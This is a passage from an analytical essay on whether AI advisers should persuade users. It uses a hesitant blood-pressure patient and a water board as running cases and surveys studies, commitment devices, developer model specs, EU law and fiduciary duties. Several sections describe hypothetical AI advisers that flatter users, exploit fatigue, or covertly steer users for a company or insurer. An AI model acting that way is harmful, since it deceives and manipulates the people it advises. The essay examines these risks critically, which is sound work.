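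How serious these objections are depends on whether an adviser should try to change people's values. Sharma and colleagues hold that people must discover their values for themselves, so an AI that substitutes its own judgement risks disempowering them, however good its intentions. But Emanuel and Emanuel want doctors to try to change some of their patients' values. Both sides would probably object to an adviser that judges somebody's marriage after hearing one side of a quarrel. They would disagree about an adviser that tells a patient she ought to care more about her health and explains why.

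### What people say they want

Many people seem to want less guidance from an AI than from a person. In *Autonomy or Guidance*, Wiesenfeld and Nov asked laypeople to compare four styles of advice in a health scenario and a financial one. Participants consistently rejected styles that restricted their autonomy. They preferred an AI to give only information, but a human expert to give a recommendation as well.

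This preference may not be stable. The blog post *People want recommendations from human experts, but “just the facts” from AI* quotes Wiesenfeld and Nov, who cite research in which people were more likely to follow a human's advice than an AI's, but the difference nearly disappeared when the AI seemed human. A developer might therefore get users to accept recommendations by giving the adviser a name and a warm voice, without making it more reliable. Wiesenfeld and Nov also observe that many people use AI systems that make decisions for them, whatever they say in surveys.

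People don't always prefer human advisers who leave decisions to them. Across six experiments with 3,867 participants, people were less likely to return to these advisers than to paternalistic ones, and judged them less competent and less helpful. The advisers didn't expect this reaction.

In *Invisible Paternalism in Agentic IS*, Mihale-Wilson (2025) reports a field study of how 305 participants reacted to AI assistants in 23 everyday scenarios. People broadly accepted what she calls soft paternalism, which here seems to mean gentle steering rather than Feinberg's rule about nonvoluntary choices. They consistently resisted assistants that acted entirely on their own, though they didn't always see such actions as reducing their autonomy. People may therefore not complain about losing control because they haven't recognised the loss.

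People may care about an adviser's reasons as well as its conclusion. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) gave 121 people in the United States and Britain a questionnaire about their values, then showed them eight everyday dilemmas, such as whether to take a promotion or keep more time for their children. Three AI advisers answered each dilemma. For someone who put family first, one adviser recommended keeping the family time because being present matters, and another recommended the same choice because refusing now would leave her free for a bigger offer later. The third recommended the promotion because the money would help her care for the children.

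Participants most often chose to consult the adviser that shared their values but recommended the opposite decision. It received 40 per cent of the choices, 8 to 10 percentage points more than either of the others. This is encouraging for honest disagreement, because it suggests that people will listen to an unwelcome recommendation if it starts from what they care about. But the researchers used the questionnaire to infer which decision fit each person's values, so some participants may have preferred the "opposite" decision all along.

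The preference weakened when participants imagined giving the advisers new tasks. The share who wanted none of the three rose from 12 per cent for consultation to 38 per cent for letting an adviser act on their behalf. Agreeing with an adviser's values doesn't seem to be enough to make people hand over control.

Surveys like these can help a developer choose how an adviser should behave before it knows anything about the user. If most people want only information from an AI, an adviser that starts by arguing will surprise them and is more likely to go against their will. But a majority can't consent for anyone else. The patient may want a recommendation even if most people don't, and an adviser that refused her one because of a survey would be ignoring her wishes.

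What people prefer also isn't always good for them. *Preferences for advisor agreement and accuracy* cites earlier findings that accurate advisers influence people more, but so do advisers who agree with them. The thumbs-up ratings in Sharma and colleagues' data suggest that people can like a conversation that puts their judgement at risk. An adviser can't infer from a preference for plain facts, stated calmly in a survey, what the patient would want after her sixth postponement. The water board's members can say how they would like their adviser to speak to them, but their preferences, however clear, can't settle what the adviser owes the customers who will pay for the burst pipes.

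## Advisers that support reflection or act on prior consent

An adviser could ask questions that help the patient think through her decision without taking a side, or it could argue with her if she has asked it to in advance. Either approach would address the objection that persuasion goes against her will. But questions may do little for someone who already knows what she ought to do, and a patient who asked to be persuaded may resent it when it happens.

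### An adviser that works from the user's own values

A shopper who cares about animal welfare may have no time to find out which eggs are really free-range, so she picks a box by its picture. In *The Artificial Moral Advisor*, Giubilini and Savulescu (2017) propose software to help people choose according to their principles. The user tells the adviser which values matter to her, and it gathers the facts and ranks the options by how well they fit those values. If she can't state her values, it prompts her to say what she thinks is right in particular cases, works out rules from her answers and stores them for next time.

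The adviser withholds very little. The main exception is that a panel of experts would build in limits to keep it from advising anyone to kill or steal, regardless of the values the user entered.

Some of the advice will surprise the user, which Giubilini and Savulescu count as an advantage. If she learns that her principles require her to give away half her income, she might give a third, or decide that she doesn't hold those principles after all. Philosophers use the term reflective equilibrium for the result of adjusting principles and particular judgements to fit each other. Giubilini and Savulescu also hope that the software could become a moral adviser "and perhaps even persuader", which would go beyond working out what her values imply.

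The ranking depends on how the patient weighs her values, which may change with her mood. Suppose she cares about travelling in retirement and about coping at work this spring. Starting the tablets now scores 9 out of 10 for travel and 3 for work, while waiting scores 4 and 9. If she gives travel 60 per cent of the weight and work 40 per cent, starting scores higher, by 6.6 to 6.0. If she reverses the weights, waiting scores higher, by 7.0 to 5.4. She could easily choose the first weights on a Sunday morning and the second on a busy Friday, and the adviser would be serving her values both times.

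### Advisers that mainly ask questions

*Why a Virtual Assistant for Moral Enhancement* (Lara, 2021) argues that AI would do more than human teaching to improve people morally only if it increased their capacity to reflect and decide for themselves. Lara prefers an assistant modelled on Socrates. The user offers an answer first, and the assistant asks whether her facts are right, her words are clear and her conclusion follows. It shows her the flaws it finds but gives no verdict. If the patient said the tablets weren't urgent, the assistant might ask whether something can be urgent over three years without being urgent this month.

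A user has to do more of the work with an adviser that asks Socratic questions than with one that ranks her options, because she need only accept or reject a ranking. After a year of Socratic questions, she may have learned to ask some of them herself. If she had relied on a ranking service and it closed down, she might decide no better than before she used it.

*The philosophic turn for AI agents* (Koralus, 2025) argues that a change of mind prompted by someone else's question can still be a person's own, because the person makes it by their own standards. It gives an example from introductory philosophy. Many students begin by thinking that knowledge is justified true belief. They are then asked about a man who looks at a broken watch that shows noon when it happens to be noon. Most say that he doesn't know the time, although his belief is true and he has a good reason for it, so they give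 up the definition.

Koralus thinks human reason aims at what he calls erotetic equilibrium, from the Greek for questioning. Roughly, a judgement is in this state if the person would keep it no matter which further questions she considered, within an appropriate range. She doesn't need to work through them all, and trying to would paralyse her. A man in a hurry who uses an app to order fish and vegetables from the nearest good restaurant may be in equilibrium without having thought about it, because he would order the same after reflection. If the app highlights the most popular dish, he may worry about missing out and order something he wouldn't stand by.

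An AI system should behave like a good philosophy tutor. The tutor makes sure the student knows the main positions and has faced the main questions, and often withholds their own opinion. The student may end up disagreeing with the tutor, provided she can defend her view against those questions.

Forethought's *Design Sketches* (2026), a rough research note on tools for better decisions, describes a similar coach called "reflection scaffolding". The coach lets the user do most of the talking, then repeats something it heard, asks a probing question or challenges a claim that seems wrong. It tries to help her separate what she wants from what she thinks she should want.

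This coach withholds its verdict, and it also hides most of its reasoning and the psychological map it builds of the user. Encrypting the map and storing it locally would protect her from outsiders, but she also needs some protection from the coach's mistakes. If it decided that she was delaying because tablets made her feel old, it might spend weeks asking about ageing when the real reason involved her mother. If she could read the map, she could correct the mistake in a minute.

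Other designs show the user information more than they ask her questions. *Self++* (Piumsomboon, 2026) is a blueprint for AI in extended reality, meaning headsets and glasses that add to or replace what the wearer sees. Its adviser compares possible futures by the user's own criteria, marks what is uncertain and reminds her of priorities she stated earlier, but it doesn't offer a single best answer. She can change the criteria, reject a line of reasoning or ask for other options.

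For the patient, this might mean walking through a Friday evening with the tablet and one without it, then two versions of her life at 66. That could make the consequences easier to grasp, but a simulated stroke is also a very vivid forecast, with the problems that vividness brings. Piumsomboon accepts that "choosing what to make legible is itself a normative act", and asks that users be able to inspect and revise the choice.

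### Whether questions improve decisions

Some evidence suggests that questions can improve reasoning. In *Don't Just Tell Me, Ask Me* (2023), Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues asked 204 people to judge the logic of socially divisive statements. Participants spotted flawed statements more often when an AI turned its explanation into a question than when it gave the explanation directly. But the AI in this experiment was always correct, so its questions pointed towards the right answer, whereas an adviser on blood pressure or water mains will sometimes be wrong.

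*Can AI-Assisted Inquiry Enhance Students' Decision-Making Skills in Socio-Scientific Issues?* (2026) reports results from a larger task. Students working on climate change improved their total score on seven decision-making steps by 5.99 points with AI-assisted inquiry, by 4.63 with inquiry alone and by 2.59 in a control group. The advantage of AI-assisted inquiry over inquiry alone was largest on later steps, such as putting a decision into practice and monitoring its results. This supports adding AI to a structured inquiry, but it doesn't show whether the AI should ask questions or answer them, because no two groups differed only in that respect.

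*LLM Support for Mathematical Problem Posing* (2026) compares the two styles, though for a different task, revising maths problems. One version of the AI showed people how to improve their problem, and the other prompted them with questions. Revision took about twice as long with questions, with a plausible range from a quarter longer to more than three times as long, and people rated the direct version as more practical. A busy patient may well give up on an adviser that always responds with questions.

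The most useful question for her may simply be when she plans to act. *Using implementation intentions prompts to enhance influenza vaccination rates* (Milkman et al., 2011) studied a company that mailed its employees the times of free flu clinics. Of those who got only the times, 33.1 per cent had the vaccine. Asking employees to write down the date they planned to go added 1.5 percentage points, which could have been chance. Asking for both a date and a time added 4.2 points.

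That prompt helped people act on a judgement, whereas a Socratic question tests the judgement. The patient's opinion that she ought to start the tablets is probably already in Koralus's equilibrium, since she would still hold it after any number of fair questions. She goes against it on the day, when the dizziness is imminent. So open-ended reflection suits people who haven't made up their minds, such as a 40-year-old who has never thought about her income at 80. A procrastinator will probably benefit more from planning questions, which also did well in the petition experiments.

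### Whether the choice of questions steers people

An adviser can take a side by choosing what to ask. It might ask the patient:

- What would a stroke do to your travel plans?
- Who would look after you?
- What will be different next month?

Or it might ask:

- How would you manage a dizzy spell at work?
- Do you know how many people in 100 take these tablets and gain nothing?
- Have you asked your doctor about alternatives?

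All six questions are fair, but a patient who heard only the first three would probably be more ready to start than one who heard only the last three.

Koralus admits that a question can be manipulative rhetoric and that "the sophist can superficially resemble the philosopher." He answers that the adviser must be seeking the truth and aim to bring the user's judgement into equilibrium. But a sincere tutor still has opinions, and Koralus allows them to guide which questions the student faces. He replies that the student can give different answers from the tutor's. This is convincing for a student with eight weeks of tutorials and a library, but the patient may have time for only three questions, and she has to answer the ones the adviser chooses.

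Hiding the adviser's opinion can also make matters worse. An adviser that favours the tablets and asks only pointed questions is persuading her while appearing neutral. If it openly recommended them, she could allow for its leaning in the questions. It should therefore tell her its opinion if she asks, and probably before she asks if that opinion has influenced its questions.

Commercial advisers raise a cruder version of the same difficulty. Erler and Müller (2025), in *AI as IA*, warn that a company could program an adviser to nudge users towards whatever benefits the company. They want advisers to give a detailed justification for every recommendation. A Socratic adviser makes no recommendations, so under this safeguard there would be no justifications to inspect.

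Developers could instead compare the questions the adviser asks different people. They could give it two simulated patients with the same medical history, one inclined to start treatment and the other to refuse it, and see whether it challenges both opinions equally hard. This test would fit among the evaluations Forethought proposes for comparing AI systems on bias, flattery and manipulation.

A fixed list of questions would help too, especially if doctors and patients wrote it together before anyone used the adviser. Koralus suggests something similar called an inquiry complex, a structured set of questions that a community of truth-seekers thinks a judgement on some subject should withstand. The community revises the questions as it learns. The list would have its own slant, but a patient could read it, add to it and see which questions the adviser had skipped.

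### Boosts and self-nudges

An adviser can teach a skill instead of helping with one decision. *Nudging and Boosting* (Hertwig and Grüne-Yanoff, 2017) calls an intervention a "boost" if it improves people's competence to make their own choices. The effect of a boost should last after the adviser has gone, whereas a nudge usually works only while it is in place. A boost also needs the person's cooperation, because nobody can learn a skill without taking part.

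The patient's adviser could teach her to turn any claim about a percentage reduction into numbers of people out of 100. She could then use the method on claims from advertisements, newspapers and the adviser itself.

*Self-nudging and the citizen choice architect* (Reijula and Hertwig, 2022) extends the idea to people's surroundings. In a self-nudge, a person applies what psychologists know about nudges to herself. The patient might put the packet beside the kettle or set her own Friday alarm. She knows what the arrangement is for and can undo it, so it raises few of the objections to nudges that somebody else designs. But she has to set it up, and a person who has put off a tablet six times may also put off moving the packet. She can also ignore her own alarm.

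### What happens when people bind themselves

A commitment device is an arrangement a person makes now so that a later choice will be harder or more costly to change. Koralus doubts that anyone would privately buy an AI agent that confronted them with gruesome warnings they disliked, unless they had no alternative. Perhaps few would, but people do sometimes choose restrictions they expect to dislike later.

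*Tying Odysseus to the Mast* (Ashraf, Karlan and Yin, 2006) tested this with a bank in the Philippines. The bank offered 710 existing or former clients an account that locked up their savings until a date or an amount they had chosen. It paid no more interest than an ordinary account, and clients could withdraw their money in certain emergencies. Of these clients, 202 (28.4 per cent) opened one. Women whose survey answers suggested present bias were more likely to do so. After a year, average savings had grown by 81 percentage points more among clients assigned to receive the offer than in the control group.

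In *Save More Tomorrow* (2004), Thaler and Benartzi describe an easier commitment that attracted more people, a pension plan in which employees agree in advance to save part of each future pay rise. The higher contributions start later and come out of a rise, so take-home pay need not fall. At the first company to try the plan, a financial consultant had advised most employees to save more straight away. The company offered the plan to those who were unwilling to follow his advice, and 78 per cent of them joined. Of those who joined, 80 per cent were still in the plan at their fourth pay rise, and average saving rates rose from 3.5 to 13.6 per cent of pay over 40 months.

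Thaler and Benartzi didn't assign these employees at random, so some of them might have saved more anyway. People could also leave whenever they liked, but few did, and it is hard to know why. Some were presumably glad of the plan. Others may have stayed because changing anything takes effort, the same reason they hadn't saved before.

Later studies found that commitments can harm the people who choose them. *When Commitment Fails* (John, 2020) reports an experiment in which low-income savers chose an instalment plan and set their own penalty for defaulting. Fifty-five per cent defaulted. People who seemed more aware of their self-control problems were less likely to sign up, perhaps because they saw that the penalty was too weak to keep them to the plan.

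Bai, Handel and colleagues (2021), in *Self-Control and Demand for Preventive Health*, studied people much like the patient. They offered people with high blood pressure in rural India commitment contracts to encourage them to see a doctor. Some of the contracts were popular, but they had no effect on visits or health, and many people paid for the commitment and then didn't go.

These failures make sense if people know they have a bias but underestimate it. Suppose the patient again faces a burden of 6 for a later benefit of 10, and believes she gives later benefits half their weight, which makes starting worth −1 to her on the day. She agrees to forfeit an amount worth 1.5 if she doesn't start on Friday, which should be enough to make her start if she is right about her bias. But if she really gives later benefits only 0.4 of their weight, starting is worth −2 to her, so she doesn't take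 the tablet and loses the money.

A forfeit of 5 would get her to start in either case, but it would also push her to start in a week when she has to lift her mother. Any penalty large enough to overcome an unexpectedly strong bias may also overcome a good reason not to start.

### A consent protocol for the patient

An adviser that only talks can do less damage than a forfeit, because the patient can still refuse without losing money. This is a reason for her agreement to cover only conversation. The invented terms below show how much she would have to decide.

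| Question | What she agrees to |
|---|---|
| What may the adviser do? | Press her to take the first tablet. It may not press her about diet, exercise or anything else. |
| What triggers it? | It is 7 pm on Friday, and she hasn't told the adviser that she has started. |
| How far may it go? | One prompt and two replies each Friday. |
| Which techniques may it use? | Accurate figures, her own written reasons, questions about her plan and honest answers to her objections. |
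| What is ruled out? | False statements, guilt, threats, forfeits, messages to her family, and timing based on signs that she is tired or upset. |
| How does she revoke it? | "Not tonight" ends the conversation. "Stop" ends the prompts, and on Sunday the adviser asks once whether she wants to resume them. No answer means no. |
| When does it expire? | When she starts, after eight Fridays, or as soon as her doctor changes the advice or she reports a new health problem. |

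She should fill this in when she isn't about to take a tablet. The adviser shouldn't talk her into it, because her permission would then be another result of its persuasion. It could mention the option once, leave every box empty and ask her to say in her own words what will happen on Fridays. A software update mustn't widen the terms without her agreement. Koralus likewise wants users to be safe from unauthorised changes to their advisers.

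The ban on watching for tiredness rules out something a well-meaning adviser might do. Forethought sketches a "guardian angel" that looks for signs of fatigue, hurry or agitation, then chooses whether to do nothing, show a subtle visual cue, ask a gentle question or give an explicit warning. The user can also let it alert someone she trusts. If she writes an angry email, it could suggest waiting until tomorrow. But if its task is to get a patient to take a tablet, it can also tell from signs of exhaustion when she is least able to resist. The patient could allow it to use these signs only for postponing a prompt.

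Suppose that on the first Friday she says work has been awful. The adviser reminds her that she wrote, "I'll say it's work. Ask me what will be different next week." She laughs and says "not tonight", and the adviser stops. On the second Friday she says her mother has come to stay and needs lifting in the mornings. The adviser accepts this reason, suggests that she ask the doctor whether she can start safely, and sends no more prompts until she has an answer. If she still hasn't started after eight Fridays, it goes back to only informing her.

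### Which self may revoke

The hard part of any such agreement is deciding what to do when she changes her mind. In Homer's story, Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens without steering towards them, so he has his sailors tie him to the mast and orders them to tie him tighter if he begs for release. Some psychiatric patients make similar arrangements, called Ulysses contracts. A person with bipolar disorder might, while well, ask doctors to treat her during a future episode of mania even if she refuses at the time. *Reasons for endorsing or rejecting self-binding directives in bipolar disorder* (Gergel et al., 2021) reports a survey of 565 people with the condition in the UK, of whom 82 per cent supported the idea. Most supporters said that their thinking becomes distorted when they are ill.

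The blood pressure patient can't give that reason. On Friday she is tired and would rather not feel dizzy, but she understands the decision. On Sunday she can weigh the dizziness against a stroke when neither is imminent, but by Friday she may have learned something new, such as that her mother has arrived. It isn't obvious that either preference should override the other, and Piumsomboon's rule that users can pause or override delegated tasks at any time favours whatever she prefers at the moment.

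The protocol lets the user silence the adviser at once on Friday, and the adviser asks her on Sunday whether to resume the prompts. If her only problem is present bias, on Sunday she will still favour starting next Friday, so she will want the prompts to resume. If she distrusts the forecast, cares less about her later years or has to lift her mother all month, starting next Friday will look bad on Sunday too, and she will let the agreement end. The delay therefore shows whether her reluctance is passing or settled, without the adviser having to press her after she has told it to stop.

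A procrastinator may also put off answering on Sunday, and the agreement will then lapse although she still wanted it. Treating silence as permission would keep more people in the scheme, but it would also let the adviser go on pressing those who had stopped reading its messages. That rule may be reasonable for a pension plan, because staying in doesn't subject anyone to an unwelcome conversation. For an adviser whose only tool is argument, ending too soon seems the smaller mistake, since the user can switch it back on at any time.

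People who want a firmer arrangement can still go to a doctor, a friend or a bank. An AI adviser could help them find a suitable one and warn them that many people choose penalties that cost them money without changing what they do.

### A board whose members change

The water board could adopt similar terms, but they wouldn't be prior consent in the same sense. The patient who binds her later self made the promise herself, while members who join the board after the next election won't have agreed to the terms. An earlier board can instead give the adviser a mandate, which has authority because that board had the power to grant it and the present members can withdraw it.

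Such a mandate might require the adviser to present the strongest honest case against deferral if anyone proposes to defer the pipe programme for a second year running. The adviser would send that case in writing to the whole board and publish it. It would not approach members privately, because it could then tell one that voters hate burst pipes and another that the engineers are losing patience, and nobody could compare the arguments. The board could end the mandate by an ordinary vote at a public meeting, but the decision would take effect from the following meeting, so that members couldn't cancel the mandate to avoid hearing the adviser's case at that meeting. The mandate would lapse after each election unless the new board renewed it.

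The board could also copy *Save More Tomorrow* and vote now for increases in water bills that begin in three years. But a member who plans to retire in two years won't have to defend the higher bills, so his vote doesn't show that he would support the programme if he had to.

His successors may then reverse the increase before it starts. The present board could make that harder by signing a long contract with a pipe supplier, much as a forfeit makes it harder for the patient to back out. But if a factory closed and the town needed half as much water, residents would keep paying for a network an earlier board chose, and the members they had since elected could do little about it. A smaller first stage, with a public decision before each later one, would give up some certainty but let new members act on what they had learned.

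## Who can hold a persuasive adviser to account

The water board's members can read their adviser's case, answer it at a public meeting and vote to end its mandate. If the patient's adviser is wrong about the tablets, however, she may not find out for years, and nobody else knows what it told her. An adviser that aims to help people can still keep giving them bad advice when no one can spot its mistakes.

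### How well-meant persuasion escapes correction

Suppose a company builds an adviser to prevent strokes and heart attacks and wants to reward it for each one prevented. But the tablets only lower the ten-year risk from 10 in 100 to 7. To have a good chance of detecting that difference by the usual statistical standards, researchers would need to follow about 1,350 patients on the tablets and as many without them for ten years.

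A company will have replaced its model many times before anyone knows whether the model's advice prevented strokes. OpenAI was still adjusting the style of one version of GPT-5.5 in May 2026 and retired GPT-5.5 from ChatGPT in October, according to Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026).

So the company rewards something it can count within a week, such as how many patients start the tablets or give the conversation a good rating. A patient who should never have taken the tablets counts as a success, just like one who needed them. Persuasion is also cheap to measure this way. In *Risks from AI persuasion* (2021), Beth Barnes calculated that 100 million dollars would pay people 20 dollars an hour to have 30 million ten-minute conversations with an AI and report their opinions afterward. That is a little over 3 dollars per conversation for data on what changes people's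 minds.

Ratings don't correct an AI adviser that presses the wrong drug on patients, because patients who have changed their minds will mostly approve of the advice, and users often like conversations that put their judgement at risk. Patients also don't compare their conversations with each other. If a doctor kept pressing the wrong drug on people, a pharmacist or colleague might eventually raise the problem. But if an AI adviser plays down the drug's risk of dizziness whenever a patient seems hesitant, each patient sees one reasonable conversation, and only someone who can read thousands of them can see the pattern.

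Doctors also make different mistakes, so one doctor's patients can learn from another doctor's patients. A single AI model may talk to millions of people and make the same mistake with all of them. Anthropic acknowledges in its January 2026 constitution for its Claude models that copies of a model make highly correlated choices and that consistent mistakes compound. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) give a small example. When OpenAI shortened some of GPT-5.2's thinking times in January 2026, it unintentionally lowered the "extended" setting too, and didn't announce a fix until early February. OpenAI could find that error by checking a setting, but a slight bias in what the model told people about blood pressure would be harder to find.

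### When persuasion does more harm than good

Suppose a person who is persuaded gains 1 if the advice is right and loses 2 if it is wrong. If the adviser is right in a share p of cases, the average result per persuaded person is p − 2(1 − p), or 3p − 2. Persuasion therefore benefits people on average only if the adviser is right more than two thirds of the time. In general, the break-even point is the loss divided by the sum of the gain and the loss, so if the loss were 9 instead of 2, the adviser would have to be right more than 90 per cent of the time.

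| How often the adviser is right | Average result per persuaded person | Total if it persuades 10,000 people | Total if it persuades 40,000 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | +0.4 | +4,000 | +16,000 |
| 60% | −0.2 | −2,000 | −8,000 |

A developer who made the 60 per cent adviser four times as persuasive would do four times as much harm, and measured compliance would also quadruple.

The averages also don't show what happens when people share an adviser. Suppose an adviser is right 80 per cent of the time, and each person gains 1 unit from right advice and loses 2 from wrong advice. If its mistakes fall on people independently, the total gain for 10,000 people will almost certainly be within a few hundred units of 4,000. If they all ask the same question and get the same answer, the average total is still 4,000, but there is an 80 per cent chance that they gain 10,000 between them and a 20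 per cent chance that they lose 20,000. If the shared answer is wrong, there is also no group with different advice whose better results might reveal the mistake.

An adviser that is right 80 per cent of the time overall may be right much less often about the people it still has to persuade. Suppose it recommends tablets to 100 patients, 80 of whom should take them. After hearing a plain forecast, 60 of those 80 start, and so do 5 of the 20 who shouldn't. The other 15 have reasons to refuse, such as a mother who needs lifting. The recommendation is right for only 20 of the 35 patients who haven't started, or 57 per cent. If the tablets gain one point for each patient who should take them and lose two for each who shouldn't, persuading all 35 would gain 20 points and lose 30.

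An adviser is wrong more often about people who refuse its advice than about people overall only if those with good reasons are more likely to refuse. They won't be if most refusals come from present bias. An adviser can also make itself more likely to be right by asking why someone is refusing and changing its advice when they have a good reason. But a company can't use its adviser's overall accuracy to justify pressing people who refuse.

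### Trust in answers that nobody can check

Barnes describes an assistant that generally sounds wise and is reliable about everyday matters, where people can tell whether it is right. People start to ask it about matters they can't check and to read the news through its summaries. It doesn't have to change their minds permanently, as long as they trust it above other sources and come back before the effect wears off. So although researchers found that the effect faded after single conversations, this would offer little protection to someone who talks to her adviser every day.

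Developers can build a manipulative adviser without intending to. Barnes expects that those who train systems on naive customer feedback will tend to get systems that tell people what they want to hear and reinforce their misconceptions. She thinks even careful developers will find it hard to train an AI to be truthful without locking in people's existing biases and assumptions. For example, an adviser trained to agree with current medical guidelines would defend them persuasively even if they were wrong.

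Barnes was unsure how much this matters. She guessed that persuasion posed about a tenth as much risk as other failures of alignment. Her reasons for doubt were that people evolved among others who tried to manipulate them, so there shouldn't be many easy ways to do it, and that fears about the decline of public reasoning have often turned out to be exaggerated. She wrote before the large experiments on AI persuasion, which found bigger effects from short conversations than the canvassing studies she relied on. But those experiments don't test her main concern, the effect of depending on one source for years.

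### What developers' own rules allow

OpenAI publishes a document called the Model Spec that describes how its models should behave. An early version included the default "Don't try to change anyone's mind". OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* describes a later aim of giving users critical feedback when appropriate without steering them with an agenda. OpenAI published a further revision on 29 October 2026, explaining in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that more capable models need to understand people's intentions and values as well as their specific instructions.

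One of the five values in the new version is human agency, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026) quotes the passage closest to the patient's case. In it, OpenAI warns that a model risks paternalism if it privately decides what someone "really" wants. But OpenAI also wants the model to consider how a user might respond to consequences she has overlooked, or to a chance to think more carefully. The model can raise these points and help her reflect, but it must not treat its prediction of her eventual decision as her decision.

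Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions* reports an example about prior consent. A user who has asked the model to stop him ordering sweets on impulse later asks for a chocolate cake. The model should ask once whether he wants to make an exception, and place the order if he confirms. If he orders cupcakes for his child's class, it shouldn't ask. So OpenAI lets the user override his earlier request after a brief check, which is a little gentler than the patient's agreement to hear one prompt and two replies each Friday.

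OpenAI also restricts how a model may use what it knows about a user. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) explains that the model shouldn't quietly slant its answers to suit her. It may take a particular side if she explicitly asks, but not because it guesses that's what she wants to hear. When it helps someone compare job offers, it may use a preference she mentioned earlier, such as predictable hours, as long as it tells her so and lets her correct it.

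Anthropic relies more on character and judgement in its constitution, a contrast Mowshowitz also draws. Anthropic wants Claude to give weight to a user's long-term flourishing as well as her immediate wishes, without being paternalistic. Claude may influence people's beliefs by legitimate means, such as evidence, sound arguments, and appeals to emotion or self-interest that are accurate and relevant. If Claude wouldn't be comfortable telling someone how it is influencing her, it should suspect something has gone wrong. When a legal activity endangers only the user, Anthropic thinks Claude should generally err on the side of her autonomy.

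Neither company has published a ruling on blood pressure tablets, but their principles seem to have these implications:

| What the patient's adviser does | OpenAI's Model Spec | Anthropic's constitution |
|---|---|---|
| Points out that she has delayed six times | Allowed, to help her reflect | Allowed, out of concern for her long-term well-being |
| Recommends the tablets and gives reasons | Allowed if she asks for its opinion, less clear if she doesn't | Allowed |
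| Argues every week without her permission | Probably not allowed | Probably not allowed |
| Prompts her every week because she asked it to | Allowed, but she can make exceptions | Allowed, and she can stop it |
| Plays on her fear of disappointing her doctor | Not allowed | Not allowed |

The two companies largely agree about this patient, but neither says how often an adviser may bring the subject up again. Mowshowitz complains that many of OpenAI's new examples have obvious answers and so don't teach the model what to do in difficult cases. The chocolate cake example is one of the easier ones, because the user had asked for help and little depends on the result.

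Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework lists capabilities that would call for stronger safeguards if a model acquired them. In September 2025 the company added harmful manipulation, an ability that someone could misuse to change people's beliefs and behaviour systematically and substantially in high-stakes settings, and that would be likely to cause severe and widespread harm. The framework isn't designed to catch an adviser that is sincere but wrong, and the patient's adviser is far below the threshold whether it informs her, nags her or lies to her. The framework would be more relevant if a government used a model to turn millions of people against vaccines.

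The companies' rules also leave room for developers who build products on a model to steer its advice. Under an earlier version of the Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025), a developer's instructions outrank a user's, and the user may not know about them. An insurer could therefore tell the patient's adviser to recommend the tablets at every opportunity without her knowing. OpenAI prohibits large-scale manipulation and undermining human autonomy, whoever gives the order. But it promises users transparency about important rules only in its own consumer products, and merely encourages outside developers to do the same. Mowshowitz found these basic commitments and the order of authority essentially unchanged in the 2026 version.

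Above all, companies write, interpret and revise these rules themselves. According to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*, OpenAI says its current models don't yet fully reflect the new version. A patient whose adviser breaks the rules can complain to the company, but the rules alone don't entitle her to anything.

### What European law forbids

Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, bans some kinds of manipulation outright. A company breaks the ban only if four things are true:

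- Its AI system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
- These distort people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
- As a result, someone makes a decision she would not otherwise have made.
- The decision causes significant harm, to her or to others, or is reasonably likely to.

A separate ban covers systems that exploit weaknesses due to age, disability or social or economic situation, again if they cause significant harm or are reasonably likely to. Companies that break either ban can be fined up to 35 million euros or 7 per cent of their worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

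The European Commission explained the bans in its February 2025 guidelines. The Commission considers persuasion lawful when the persuader is open about its aims, gives people relevant and accurate information, and leaves them able to weigh it and choose freely. The persuader can appeal to emotions as well as reason. The adviser that tells the patient "I think you should start this Friday" and explains why is therefore well within the law.

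But a dishonest adviser might be too. If it told her that the clinic was about to run out of tablets, it would be using a deceptive technique to get a decision she wouldn't otherwise have made. The tablets would probably do her good, though, so the fourth condition wouldn't be met. In its guidelines, the Commission discusses a similar case, a therapeutic chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to help people give up habits such as smoking. It concludes that the chatbot isn't likely to cause significant harm, because the long-term health benefits outweigh the temporary discomfort of quitting.

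Article 5 thus does little to stop an adviser from manipulating people for their own good if the adviser is right. If it is wrong, the authorities have to show significant harm, and the evidence may take ten years to emerge. The article does cover systems that distort behaviour unintentionally, so a company can't avoid it simply by claiming good intentions. Other laws may also apply, such as those on consumer protection and medical devices. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can settle what the article means.

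### A duty of loyalty

Lawyers, doctors and investment advisers often have a fiduciary duty to act in their client's best interests and not exploit the client for their own gain. Erickson (2026) proposes the same standard for conversational AI in *Who Does Your AI Work For?* He argues that because these systems present themselves as attentive advisers and learn intimate facts about people, the companies behind them should accept the responsibilities of that role.

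Under his proposal, a company could still try to keep users engaged, but only where this didn't conflict with their interests. It would have to protect what they told it. It would also have to disclose conflicts of interest, remove them, or have its system decline to answer. For instance, a platform funded by payday lenders would have to disclose that funding to a user who asked about small-business loans. The test is whether a reasonable person would consider the adviser compromised.

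Erickson replies to three objections to a duty of loyalty for AI advisers. The first is that a tool can't owe anyone loyalty. He answers that the duty would fall on the companies that design and deploy the adviser, and that an adviser, unlike a hammer, offers guidance on every part of a person's life. The second is that the duty is unworkable. He replies that law firms and medical practices could have said the same, yet they manage. The third is that a loyal adviser would be overbearing and might, for example, refuse to discuss which vape to buy. He thinks it should warn the user but still give her the information, and refuse only egregious requests. He admits that it is hard to separate the harms an adviser should prevent from the risks people should be free to take. He suggests considering how severe and likely the harm is, whether it is acute or chronic, and whether it affects others.

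Lina Khan and David Pozen raised a different objection in *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries* (2019), written about an earlier proposal for social media companies. Directors already owe loyalty to their company and its shareholders, so if the company makes its money by keeping users engaged, they can't also put users first. A duty that ignored this conflict might only make the business look respectable. Erickson accepts that commercial incentives conflict with the duty but hopes that loyal companies will earn more trust in the long run. That is more plausible for a company that sells subscriptions than for one that sells its users' attention to advertisers.

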